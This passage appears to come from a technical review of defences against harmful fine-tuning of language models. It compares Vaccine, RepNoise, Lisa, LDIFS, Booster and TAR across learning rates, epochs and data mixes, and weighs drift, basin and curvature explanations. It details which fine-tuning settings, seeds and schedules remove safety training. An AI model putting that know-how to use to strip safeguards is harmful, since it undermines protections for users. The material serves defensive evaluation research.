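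Vaccine led SFT by 6.3 points at a learning rate of 1e-7, by 4.3 points at 1e-6, and by almost nothing at 1e-5. Vaccine did better than SFT at 1e-5 in its original test, but this attack was harder. It used 1,000 harmful examples, compared with at most 200 in the original, and probably lasted five times as long.

RepNoise did no better than SFT at any learning rate up to 1e-4. It was 4.3 points better at 1e-3, but this may be luck. With 1,000 test prompts, two equally safe models could easily differ by three or four points by chance, and the table contains 20 comparisons with SFT, which makes it more likely that at least one shows a gap this large.

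The results for Lisa and LDIFS look more like those of a defence that works at small learning rates and fails at larger ones. Lisa led SFT by about 15 points at 1e-6 and 1e-5, 4.6 at 1e-4 and 2.5 at 1e-3. LDIFS led by 21.1 points at 1e-5, 9.3 at 1e-4 and 1.3 at 1e-3. But where their leads were largest, both models were much worse at mathematics than the SFT model.

### Raising the number of epochs

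Huang and colleagues then varied the number of epochs. The caption of their epoch graph gives the learning rate as 1e-5, but this seems to be a mistake, at least for their epoch table. The table's 20-epoch results are identical to the 1e-4 results above for every method, so the rate must have been 1e-4.

| Epochs | SFT | Vaccine | RepNoise | Lisa | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5 (21.0%) | 75.8 (20.4%) | 76.3 (19.7%) | 55.4 (4.5%) | 56.7 (4.9%) |
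| 5 | 78.9 (25.8%) | 82.1 (26.0%) | 79.5 (26.2%) | 54.8 (4.5%) | 61.5 (5.0%) |
| 10 | 79.9 (26.5%) | 79.6 (25.1%) | 79.0 (26.1%) | 71.5 (21.7%) | 64.9 (5.7%) |
| 20 | 77.8 (21.9%) | 80.6 (24.2%) | 80.2 (23.5%) | 73.2 (21.9%) | 68.5 (6.1%) |
| 40 | 78.7 (24.6%) | 80.4 (22.6%) | 80.8 (22.7%) | 75.0 (24.4%) | 72.4 (6.1%) |

Vaccine and RepNoise were no better than SFT even after one epoch. This is a worse result for them than the paper's conclusion suggests, because at 1e-4 the first epoch did nearly all the damage. Testing whether longer training breaks these two defences requires a lower learning rate or less harmful data, so that they work at the start.

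Vaccine and RepNoise did no better than SFT in a test with little harmful data. Huang and colleagues cut the fine-tuning set for SST2, the film-review task, to 100 examples, 20 of them harmful. After 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-4, the harmful score was 65.5 for SFT, 66.4 for Vaccine and 66.5 for RepNoise.

The one-epoch result for RepNoise conflicts with the original research, in which Rosati and colleagues reported that their main model withstood one epoch of fine-tuning at every learning rate below 3e-4. One epoch in *Antidote* contains 1,000 harmful examples, the same number as in their smaller attacks, and the learning rate of 1e-4 is well below 3e-4. RepNoise still scored 76.3, almost the same as SFT's 76.5.

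Several differences could explain this. Rosati and colleagues defended Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, while Huang and colleagues started from the version without safety training and applied the defence through LoRA. Huang and colleagues also changed the weights of RepNoise's loss terms because the default values made training unstable. Their result is therefore good evidence against their version of RepNoise but weaker evidence against the original.

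### When Lisa starts to learn

With Lisa, the model is still safe after one and five epochs, with harmful scores of about 55, but it has learned nothing from the user's data. Its accuracy at both points is 4.5%, almost the same as that of the SFT model trained at a learning rate of 1e-7, which had barely changed. Once it starts learning, between five and ten epochs, accuracy jumps to 21.7% and the harmful score to 71.5.

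The same thing happened on SST2 when Huang and colleagues varied the number of examples. These runs all used 20 epochs, a learning rate of 1e-4 and 20% harmful data.

| Examples | SFT | Lisa | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.5 (92.2%) | 52.8 (26.7%) | 55.7 (87.7%) |
| 1,000 | 76.9 (94.7%) | 52.4 (33.7%) | 64.6 (91.2%) |
| 2,000 | 77.8 (94.3%) | 54.0 (49.5%) | 67.1 (92.3%) |
| 3,000 | 80.7 (94.5%) | 64.3 (91.2%) | 68.9 (92.4%) |
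| 5,000 | 79.4 (95.2%) | 68.2 (93.2%) | 72.3 (93.2%) |

With up to 2,000 examples, Lisa did no better on SST2 than guessing, which would give about 50%, and its harmful score stayed at the starting level. With 3,000, it learned the task, but its harmful score rose by about ten points. Huang and colleagues themselves call Lisa's accuracy in this test "unacceptably low".

With a batch size of five, Lisa began to learn SST2 between 8,000 and 12,000 steps, and GSM8K between 5,000 and 10,000. These ranges overlap, so the change may depend more on the length of training than on the task.

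The learning rate seems to matter less than expected. Lisa reached 13.6% on GSM8K after 20 epochs at 1e-5, but only 4.5% after five epochs at 1e-4, even though each weight could move 2.5 times as far in the second run. Lisa's moving reference point could explain this, because the model may need many rounds to get far from its starting point, however large the steps are. This doesn't explain why the change is so sudden, and the paper doesn't explain it either.

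### Comparing the defences at equal accuracy

A provider can reduce harm without any defence by lowering the learning rate. Lowering it from 1e-5 to 1e-6 for SFT cut the harmful score from 80.1 to 70.3, but also cut accuracy from 23.1% to 14.0%. A lower learning rate takes no extra computing time, whereas Vaccine and RepNoise doubled the time needed for alignment, and LDIFS made fine-tuning take 50% longer and nearly doubled its memory use. A defence is worth using only if it gives a better trade-off between safety and accuracy than a lower learning rate does.

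Comparing methods at the same accuracy is fairer than comparing them at the same learning rate, where a defence that merely slows down learning will look safer. At the same accuracy, each model has learned about the same amount of the user's task. The next table compares the closest matches in accuracy from the two sweeps.

| GSM8K accuracy | SFT harmful score | Lisa harmful score | LDIFS harmful score |
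|---|---|---|---|
| About 4% | 52.8 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| About 14% | 70.3 | 64.4 | 78.5 |
| About 22% | 77.8 | 73.2 | Not reached |
| About 24.5% | 78.7 | 75.0 | Not reached |

Lisa keeps an advantage of roughly four to six points. Its lead had seemed to be almost 16 points at a learning rate of 1e-5, so most of that lead came from learning less.

LDIFS does worse than no defence. Even where its accuracy was only 6.1%, its harmful score was 68.5 after 20 epochs and 72.4 after 40, close to what SFT scored at 14% accuracy. Its penalty on changes in activations held back the mathematics much more than the harmful behaviour. This may be because the model has to develop new skills to solve the problems, whereas it can already write harmful answers and only has to stop refusing.

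Vaccine and RepNoise have no exact match at around 14%, but we can estimate one by interpolating linearly between SFT's results at learning rates of 1e-7 and 1e-6. This gives a harmful score of about 65 at Vaccine's accuracy of 10.9%, and about 68 at RepNoise's 12.6%. Their actual scores were 66.0 and 70.1, so neither did better than SFT at a lower learning rate.

Few providers would accept 14% accuracy when 25% is available, but this comparison is limited evidence. It covers one model and one task, and the paper reports one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. With 1,000 test problems, an accuracy of 14% is uncertain by about two points either way.

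The conclusion about LDIFS is the least certain, because it depends mostly on one result at a learning rate of 1e-3, which is 1,000 times the rate at which SFT reached the same accuracy. Such large steps may do damage that LDIFS would avoid at a lower rate with a weaker penalty. Huang and colleagues chose the penalty's strength from five values spaced a factor of ten apart, and the best value for one task may be far too strong for another.

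On SST2, LDIFS with 2,000 examples had a harmful score of 67.1 and an accuracy of 92.3%. SFT with 100 examples had almost the same results, at 65.5 and 92.2%, so a provider could have done as well as LDIFS by throwing away 95% of the user's data and training normally. Lisa with 3,000 examples was also close, at 64.3 and 91.2%. The SFT run used far fewer harmful examples, which would be unfair in a test of how well a method resists a given attack, but a provider is free to train on less data.

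### Other tasks and models

Vaccine and RepNoise also did poorly at 1e-4 in tests beyond GSM8K. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-2 on AGNEWS (news classification) and AlpacaEval (general instructions), and Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on SST2. Neither defence scored more than two points better than SFT in any of these default runs.

A small amount of harmful data was enough to remove the early advantage of RepNoise and Vaccine over SFT. After fine-tuning on clean SST2 data, the harmful score was 42.4 for RepNoise, 44.8 for Vaccine and 52.3 for SFT. When 5% of the data (250 examples) was harmful, the scores were 79.2, 80.2 and 76.7.

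At the default setting, Lisa did better than SFT on every task and model. Its lead ranged from 4.6 points on GSM8K to 15.0 points for Mistral-7B, where it lost less than one point of accuracy. LDIFS beat SFT by 7.1 to 10.8 points and lost at most about six points of accuracy outside GSM8K. However, these comparisons use equal learning rates, and SST2 accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

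### Tests at a lower learning rate

*Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the same defences on a model that was much safer to begin with. The work is not fully independent, because Tiansheng Huang is a co-author and the paper proposes a competing defence. But its set-up fills a gap in *Antidote*, because Vaccine and RepNoise had a real advantage that they could lose.

The researchers aligned Llama-2-7B on 5,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned it with rank-32 LoRA on 1,000 examples, usually from GSM8K. Fine-tuning ran for 20 epochs with a batch size of 10, for a total of 2,000 steps, at a learning rate of 2e-5. SFT's harmful score was only 5.2 after fine-tuning on clean data.

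They measured the SFT, Vaccine and RepNoise models after different numbers of steps, with 10% harmful data. In all three, the loss on harmful answers fell and the harmful score rose as training went on, though more slowly for Vaccine and RepNoise. This is better evidence about long training than *Antidote*'s epoch table, because the defences were working at the start and only the number of steps changed.

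The result of testing a defence can also depend on when the test stops. In the SFT model, the harmful loss fell from the beginning, but the harmful score rose only slightly until the last few hundred steps, when it rose sharply. Stopping a little earlier would have made the same model look much safer.

The next table gives the harmful scores after training on GSM8K. It includes two defences that *Antidote* did not test: Booster, which simulates a harmful training step, and constrained SFT, which protects the first few tokens of an answer.

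| Harmful data | SFT | Vaccine | RepNoise | Booster | Constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.5 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 10% | 45.8 | 25.4 | 32.0 | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| 15% | 56.2 | 40.3 | 42.9 | 60.7 | 48.1 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 69.3 | 57.3 |

With 10% harmful data, RepNoise was 13.8 points safer than SFT and nearly as accurate (15.8% against 16.2%), so here it did more than slow down learning. Vaccine was safer still but solved only 13.5% of the problems. With 50% harmful data, RepNoise scored 73.4 and Vaccine scored 76.0.

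Constrained SFT was originally tested for only about 50 steps. When Wang and colleagues ran it for 2,000 steps with 10% harmful data, it was still about ten points better than SFT, but more than a third of its answers were unsafe. They started from a model with different safety training, so the longer run may not be the only reason for the weaker result.

The results for Vaccine and RepNoise were much worse on other tasks.

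| Task | SFT | Vaccine | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 25.4 | 32.0 |
| SST2 | 55.5 | 53.8 | 61.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 23.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |
| AGNEWS | 54.3 | 54.9 | 58.1 |

On datasets other than GSM8K, Vaccine beat SFT by at most 1.7 points, and RepNoise was always worse than SFT. Both defences also had problems on another model, Qwen2-7B. RepNoise scored 33.6, worse than SFT's 12.5. Vaccine scored better than SFT, at 9.0, but its accuracy was almost 12 points lower.

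Even the choice of test prompts can reverse a result. The scores above use prompts from BeaverTails, as do all the harmful scores in *Antidote*. When Wang and colleagues used AdvBench prompts to test models fine-tuned with 10% harmful data, Vaccine scored 49.6, SFT 17.7 and RepNoise 8.5. Judged by these figures alone, Vaccine is harmful and RepNoise works well.

The SST2 results also suggest that a modest rise in the learning rate can greatly weaken Booster. Its original test used a learning rate of 1e-5. Doubling that rate coincided with a large loss of protection, even though the model, number of fine-tuning examples, share of harmful data, batch size and number of epochs were the same.

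| Method | Original Booster test, 1e-5 | *Panacea* test, 2e-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Vaccine | 28.3 | 53.8 |
| Booster | 8.3 | 49.5 |

Booster's lead shrank from 25.4 points to 6.0. Besides using a different learning rate, Wang and colleagues gave Booster fewer harmful examples to train against and used different settings for the defence. But SFT has no such settings, and its score also rose by more than 20 points, so the attack itself must have been considerably stronger.

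The choice of defence settings complicates all of these comparisons. Wang and colleagues searched five values for the size of Vaccine's perturbation and chose 20, while *Antidote* used 2. The two papers also used quite different weights for RepNoise. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a poor choice of Vaccine's perturbation size or Booster's simulated step can make the defence fail or destabilise training. Some of *Antidote*'s negative results could therefore reflect poor tuning. But a provider would have to tune a defence before knowing what users will upload, so a method that works only with the right settings for each task would be hard to use.

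Wang and colleagues also tested SaLoRA, a defence that restricts LoRA to preserve safety training. Its harmful score with 10% harmful data was 1.1, far below every other method's, but the model learned almost nothing, solving only 3.9% of the mathematics problems.

### Repeating the same attack

Neither paper reports how much its results vary between repeated runs. Qi and colleagues showed why reporting this variation matters in their study of safeguards for open-weight models. The study covered RepNoise and TAR, which trains against 64-step attacks.

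The attacks on RepNoise described earlier changed the original procedure only by shuffling the training data. Each attack was run five times. The originally reported scores fell within the range of these results, so the first experiments were not wrong. But at the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one.

TAR had the same problem. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed it could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues repeated three of those attacks, each with 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 2e-5, and found that changing the random seed alone could break the defence.

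Other small changes also had large effects. Results could differ when the researchers used another implementation of the same training procedure or tested the model with a different prompt template. They also attacked TAR with new training configurations. One kept the original data, peak learning rate and number of steps, but raised the rate gradually over the first 100 steps and then lowered it, whereas the original attacks had mostly held it constant. The learning rate and number of epochs therefore do not fully describe an attack, and a defence that holds at a certain rate in one set-up may fail at the same rate in another.

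A gap of a few points between two methods in *Antidote*'s tables could therefore easily disappear in another run, and that includes Lisa's advantage at equal accuracy. The broader pattern is more reliable. Vaccine and RepNoise failed to beat SFT by any useful margin at a learning rate of 1e-4 across four tasks, three models and every number of epochs tested, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

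How much the variation matters depends on who is fine-tuning the model. Qi and colleagues distinguish between protecting the average user, who might remove a safeguard by accident, and stopping a determined attacker. An average over many runs is a reasonable measure of protection against accidents, but not of protection against attackers.

They recommend that developers claim protection only against a clearly defined set of attacks, and compare this to how testers certify safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent rating for a fine-tuning defence would have to specify the learning rates, number of steps, type of data and training method it covers, and how many repeated attacks the defence survived.

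## Why safety falls as the weights move further

Researchers have offered three explanations for why a higher learning rate or a longer run removes more of a model's safety. One is embedding drift, in which the activations on safety data move away from their aligned values. Another is that the model stays safe only within a region around its aligned weights, called the safety basin. The newest, from February 2026, is that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the training path towards the weights that safety depends on. All three could be partly true, but they predict different patterns of decline, so measurements during training can help to tell them apart.

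### Embedding drift

In *Antidote*, Huang and colleagues ran the aligned model and the fine-tuned model on the same safety data and measured

drift = ‖e(w_tuned) − e(w_aligned)‖

where e(w) stands for the activations that a model with weights w produces on that data. Drift grew when they raised the learning rate, and it also grew with the number of epochs. This happened with ordinary SFT and with the four older defences. The paper plots these results without listing the values, so they give the direction of the trend but not its steepness.

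Huang and colleagues argue that Lisa and LDIFS fail because large steps or many epochs make the model drift from its aligned state despite the penalty. For Vaccine and RepNoise, they say only that a larger learning rate makes it easier to undo the robustness added during alignment, which mostly restates the result.

Drift may cause the loss of safety or only accompany it. One result in *Antidote* looks causal. Its repair step sets some of the weights to zero in a model already fine-tuned with SFT. This lowered the drift considerably, and on GSM8K at a learning rate of 1e-4 it also cut the harmful score from 77.8 to 65.3. But the repair targets weights that matter for harmful answers, and it lowered accuracy from 21.9% to 16.1%. Since it changed much besides the drift, the lower drift could be a by-product rather than the reason the harmful score fell.

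Other results count against total drift as the cause of the safety loss. SFT's harmful score was almost the same at learning rates of 1e-5 and 1e-3, although drift kept growing over that range. In the stress test described earlier, Lu and colleagues held drift nearly constant while the model became much more harmful. That attack produced much less drift than training on a harmless task normally did, so a provider that set a drift limit low enough to catch it would also reject many harmless models.

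Total drift adds up changes in thousands of directions, most of which probably have nothing to do with refusal. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) measures only the change along a "safety direction" in the activations. After fine-tuning on reasoning data, a 7-billion-parameter model moved away from safety in every layer examined. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the shifts were large but went towards safety in some layers and away from it in others, so the average was close to zero (−0.013). Safety fell most on the prompts whose activations moved furthest from the safety direction. This is still a correlation, but it is more specific than one with total drift, and it would explain how a model can lose its safety while its total drift stays the same.

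Distance in the weights has a similar weakness as a measure. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* studied general abilities, not safety, and found that models could move similar distances from their starting weights and end up with very different abilities. Many methods meant to stabilise training only changed how fast a model moved along the same curve of task performance against lost ability. Similarly, Lisa mostly slowed learning in *Antidote*.

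### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, changed models' weights directly, without any training, and checked how much change their safety could survive. They plotted

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

where θ stands for the aligned weights, d for a random direction and S for the attack success rate. They scaled d to match the length of each layer's weights, so α = 0.1 means a change of 10% in every layer. At each of 20 values of α, they gave the model 80 harmful prompts from AdvBench and counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

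Peng and colleagues tested four models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters), and all of them stayed about as safe as before under small changes to their weights. Beyond a certain distance, their safety collapsed almost all at once. Scores on questions about mathematics, history and policy instead declined gradually from the start. The researchers report that the models still wrote fluently when attack success was high, so garbled text doesn't explain the collapse in safety.

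They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples for five epochs and saved the weights after each one. Each epoch moved the model further from its aligned weights, until it was outside the basin and attacks succeeded 95.4% of the time. When they added 100 safe examples and trained for ten epochs, attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time. At the same batch size, the second run would have taken four times as many steps, so leaving the basin depends on the direction of the steps as well as their number.

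Large learning rates are dangerous because they let the model leave the basin in fewer steps. If the edge is at distance r along the training path and each step covers at most s, the model needs at least r/s steps to get out. Raising the learning rate tenfold raises s tenfold, so the model can leave in a tenth of the steps. Large steps also give a defence fewer chances to pull the model back before it reaches the edge. Defences that train against simulated attacks are also weakened because they prepare the model for much shorter movements than real fine-tuning produces.

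### Why the random basin is too wide

The widths from random directions can't be used for r, because random changes do unusually little damage. When a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, adding a random change ΔW of length F changes the output by about F‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of entries in x. If ΔW lines up with x, the output changes by F‖x‖, which is 64 times as much in most layers of Llama-2-7B, where d is 4,096. Training produces changes that line up with the layer's inputs, because the layer's gradient is built from those inputs.

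In the ten-example attack on Llama-2 by Qi and colleagues, no weight could move more than about 0.00025. The model's weights are typically around 0.02 in size, so the attack changed them by roughly 1% at most. Peng and colleagues' safety metric averages over values of α from −0.5 to 0.5, and 20 points across that range would be about 5% apart. Harmful training can therefore destroy much of a model's safety by moving the weights a fraction of the distance between two neighbouring points on their graph.

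Other measurements also show that the safe distance depends on direction. In the AsFT tests described earlier, Llama-2 stayed safe about 13 times further along the alignment direction than along the harmful one. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) compares random directions with the worst possible one, along which a model quickly loses all its abilities. Fine-tuning falls between the two. Some harmless fine-tuning behaves much like a random change, but the basin gets narrower and steeper when the new data differs from the model's earlier training data. The paper argues that the size of the random-direction basin still limits the damage that fine-tuning or a jailbreak can do, so a wide basin may be worth having even though it overstates the safe distance.

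Peng and colleagues propose a score called VISAGE for predicting how vulnerable a model is to fine-tuning. It averages the safety margin over random changes to the weights, leaving out points where every attack succeeds, so it reflects the depth of the basin more than its width. Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After training on ten harmful examples, attacks succeeded 85.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 89.2% on Vicuna. Llama-2 was less vulnerable, as expected from its higher score, but this is a small difference between two models, and neither was meaningfully safe after the training.

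### Watching the edge during training

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model during training instead of perturbing it afterwards. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a general instruction dataset. To get a "danger direction", they trained a separate copy on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from that copy's weights. At each step of the harmless run, they measured how far the model had moved in that direction.

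The model moved quickly at first, from 0 to 6.0 on their scale, while its safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that moderate drift did limited damage to the model's safety, which collapsed once the model left the safe region. This is better evidence for a basin than the random perturbations, because it comes from a real training run. They found the same pattern with two danger directions, made from different harmful datasets. Movement along a separately trained safety direction stayed near zero.

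The sharp edge may come partly from how models select words. Suppose training steadily makes a compliant opening more likely and a refusal less likely. With deterministic decoding, which Peng and colleagues used, the model refuses until the compliant opening becomes more likely than the refusal, then switches to compliance. This may be why the undefended model's harmful score in *Panacea* jumped so late in training. The explanation requires many prompts to have similar safety margins, since otherwise they would flip at different times and the average score would rise gradually.

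### How curvature could bend the path

Neither drift nor the basin explains why training on harmless data would make a model less safe. Safety seems to depend on a few directions in a space with billions of dimensions, so training on an unrelated task should nearly always miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training may well miss these directions at first but then curves towards them. Their theory has three conditions.

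- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Safety is sensitive to weight changes in only a few directions. Springer and colleagues find these directions with the Fisher information matrix, F, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter the probabilities of the model's answers.
- **Initial orthogonality.** At the start, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights change, the gradient changes too, and it turns towards the sensitive directions.

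A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Both start at 0. Safety depends only on b, and the safety loss is ½b². The user's task initially pulls only on a, with strength 1, but changing a creates a pull on b of strength a. After a short training time t, a has moved by about t. The pull on b has therefore grown from 0 to t, with an average of t/2, so b has moved by about t²/2. Substituting this into the safety loss gives

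½ × (t²/2)² = t⁴/8

The safety loss is about 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 and about 0.0002 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

The general argument follows the same steps. Let g be the fine-tuning gradient at the aligned weights θ*, and H the matrix that gives the change in the gradient as the weights move. If training follows the gradient continuously, then

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms in t³ and higher

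The first term is movement in the original direction, and the second is the bend. Initial orthogonality keeps the first term close to zero in the sensitive directions. Under curvature coupling, the second term has a strength of at least γ in those directions when weighted by F. Movement in the sensitive directions is therefore at least about γt²/2.

Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model is as good as possible at the safety behaviour in question. The safety loss therefore has zero slope there, and for small movements it grows with the square of the distance. Early in training, the loss is at least about half the square of γt²/2, which is γ²t⁴/8.

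With ordinary gradient descent, t is approximately the learning rate times the number of steps. Doubling either one would multiply this bound by 16, and raising either one tenfold would multiply it by 10,000. The theorem applies only up to some unspecified time t₀, and no real safety loss can keep growing like that over a long run.

### How far the fourth-power result reaches

Explicitly harmful data doesn't fit the second condition. Training on harmful answers immediately makes refusals less likely, so its gradient should point into the sensitive directions from the first step. Springer and colleagues treat this as a separate, simpler case, in which movement grows in proportion to t and the safety loss grows with t², so doubling the training time quadruples the loss. Fourth-power growth mainly concerns harmless data, and defences that remove the sensitive part of each update. If a defence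 identifies the sensitive directions only once, curvature can later move the weights in directions that reduce safety, even though the first steps were safe.

The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps, while nearly all the defence experiments use AdamW. In the two-weight example without noise, Adam's scaling would move b at roughly full speed from the second step, even though its gradient is tiny. Movement in b would then grow with t and the safety loss with t². Noise from random batches weakens this effect in practice, but there is no reason to expect exactly a fourth power from AdamW.

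The proof also has a gap. It bounds the error term in the safety-loss theorem by a multiple of t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so subtracting the error can cancel the fourth-power term in the period the result is meant to cover. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic, but a real model's loss is not, so the general result needs a tighter bound on the error. The small first-order pull that the second condition allows causes a similar problem, because it can outweigh the t² term at the very beginning.

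### What the curvature experiments measured

Springer and colleagues checked the low-rank structure and tested a measure called the overlap score on models that had finished training. They didn't track how safety changed with training time, so they didn't measure fourth-power growth. They also didn't compute the curvature coupling, which they say would take too much computation.

The test of the low-rank structure used gradients from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, compressed to 4,096 dimensions, to build an approximate Fisher matrix for each part of the model. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the theory requires. However, if each answer contributes one gradient, the matrix can't have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the model, so only the decline within those 100 is evidence about safety.

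The overlap score is

ΔWᵀ F ΔW

where ΔW stands for the compressed weight change from fine-tuning. A high score means that the model has moved a long way in sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues compared it with harmfulness on 520 AdvBench prompts, which a judge model graded from 1 to 5. The table gives the average grades for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 1.11 before fine-tuning. "Alpaca, selected" contains 100 ordinary-looking examples that other researchers had picked because they damage safety.

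| Training data | LoRA | Full-parameter |
|---|---|---|
| SAMSum summaries | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| GSM8K, 100 random | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, 100 random | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Alpaca, selected | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Explicitly harmful | 4.89 | 4.51 |

With full-parameter training, the overlap score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, although it missed the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, it did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new directions that a Fisher matrix calculated before training can't capture. This seriously limits the score's usefulness here, because most of the defence papers, including *Antidote*, use LoRA.

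The table also contradicts the paper's statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. Under LoRA, Llama's grades after training on SAMSum and GSM8K were no higher than before. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts damage only when all three conditions hold. But the paper's results don't support its description of alignment loss as unavoidable.

The LoRA run that Wang and colleagues tracked fits the curvature account poorly. Under that account, sensitive movement grows with t² and so should accelerate, but movement in the danger direction was fastest at the start and then slowed. This isn't decisive, because their danger direction differs from the Fisher directions, and the accelerating period could have been too short to notice. Still, the sudden part of the collapse in that run came from how safety responded to movement, not from movement speeding up late in training.

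### The plateau near 80%

In *Antidote*'s tests, SFT's harmful score levelled off at about 80, and neither a hundredfold rise in the learning rate nor training for 40 epochs pushed it much higher. The safety basin explains this plateau most directly. A model that has left the basin has little safety left to lose, so moving further makes little difference. Embedding drift doesn't predict a plateau, because it kept growing after the score stopped rising. The curvature result is a lower bound for early training and can't explain the later plateau.

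But a plateau is only modest evidence for the basin, because any percentage must level off somewhere. The basin also doesn't explain why the score levels off at 80. The moderation model misses 7.71% of harmful items, so even a model that always answered harmfully would score only about 92. The rest of the gap probably comes from prompts that a fully compliant model can answer harmlessly. Raising the share of harmful training data to 50% barely changed the score, which suggests that the prompts and scoring limit it more than the strength of the attack does.

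The rise before the plateau is the more informative part of the curve, but *Antidote*'s data covers it poorly. The model was already unsafe on about half the prompts at the start, and its score reached the plateau after only two tenfold increases in the learning rate. With gaps that wide, the results can't distinguish a sharp edge from growth with the square or the fourth power of training time. Telling these apart would require a model that starts out safe and is tested at many closely spaced points.

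Some of what safety training built may survive fine-tuning even when there is a high plateau. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) compared three models' losses on 330 harmful items before and after fine-tuning on Dolly. The two sets of losses had correlations of 0.85 to 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 on code, medical and reading-comprehension data. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without destroying it. But correlation ignores any change that affects all items equally, so a model could become more willing to answer every harmful request and still have a correlation near 1. Because Dolly is harmless, the results also don't show whether the same structure survives thousands of steps of training on harmful answers.

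## Whether users need large learning rates and many epochs, and who sets them

A provider could forbid the large learning rates and long runs at which the older defences fail worst. Huang and colleagues argue in *Antidote* that this would sacrifice too much accuracy, because users need such settings to do well on their own tasks. Their results support only part of that argument.

### How much training GSM8K takes

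SFT with no defence needs a minimum amount of training to learn GSM8K's mathematics problems. But when it was trained for 20 epochs, its accuracy levelled off by a learning rate of 1e-5, and raising the rate to 1e-3 added only 0.2 points. At a rate of 1e-4, accuracy rose by about five points between the first epoch and the fifth, and showed no clear gain after that.

The learning rate and the number of epochs can partly substitute for each other. If each epoch took 1,000 steps, a trained weight could move by at most 0.02 in 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-6, 0.1 in one epoch at 1e-4, and 0.2 in 20 epochs at 1e-5. Accuracy rose in the same order, from 14.0% to 21.0% to 23.1%. Above 0.2, accuracy showed no clear trend, even when the limit on movement was 100 times higher. So users need the weights to be able to move a certain amount, but they don't need the largest settings for this, as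 the original Vaccine tests had already suggested.

Even the smallest settings that teach the task are enough to remove the model's safety. The harmful score was 80.1 after 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5, and 76.5 after a single epoch at 1e-4. At 1e-6, accuracy rose about half as much as it did at 1e-5, but the harmful score rose almost two-thirds as much. Huang and colleagues tested nothing between those two rates. A rate in between probably wouldn't teach the mathematics without also weakening the model's refusals, since the harmful score had already made more of its rise than accuracy had at 1e-6.

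A high learning rate is easier to justify when the provider uses Lisa or LDIFS, because their penalties limit learning. Lisa needed a rate of 1e-4 to match SFT's accuracy, and LDIFS didn't match it at any rate tested. Vaccine and RepNoise, which leave the user's training run unchanged, learned at least as much as SFT at 1e-5, so they didn't need a higher rate. Much of the need for high rates therefore comes from the penalties, and a provider who raises the rate to recover the lost accuracy also loses much of the safety.

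### Tasks that need more repetition

GSM8K is only one task, and some data takes many passes to learn. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. They compared three schedules of 640 steps each.

| Examples | Batch size | Epochs | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
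|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 256 | 8 | 66.0% | 63.3% |
| 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,480 | 32 | 1 | 48.0% | 46.8% |

Eight passes over an eighth of the data worked much better than one pass over all of it. Scores outside mathematics often fell early in training and recovered later, so a user who stopped after one epoch might wrongly conclude that the data was no good. But sixteen epochs at a constant learning rate of 1e-4 lowered scores on most of the tests, including mathematics.

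Many epochs need not mean many steps, though. Ren and colleagues trained for eight epochs in only 640 steps by using batches of 256. Their learning rate peaked at 5e-5 and fell during training, so no weight could move much more than 0.016. The equivalent figure for *Antidote*'s default run is about 2. This comparison is rough, because the limit for a LoRA run applies only to the small added matrices, but it shows that we can infer little from the number of epochs without the batch size.

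The same training made the models less safe. They began to justify harmful requests in their written reasoning, for instance as "for educational purposes", before answering them. Safety fell much more with the reasoning included than with only the final solutions. These models had no safety training, so the result doesn't directly measure lost alignment, but a provider could not assume that this kind of data is harmless just because it is all mathematics.

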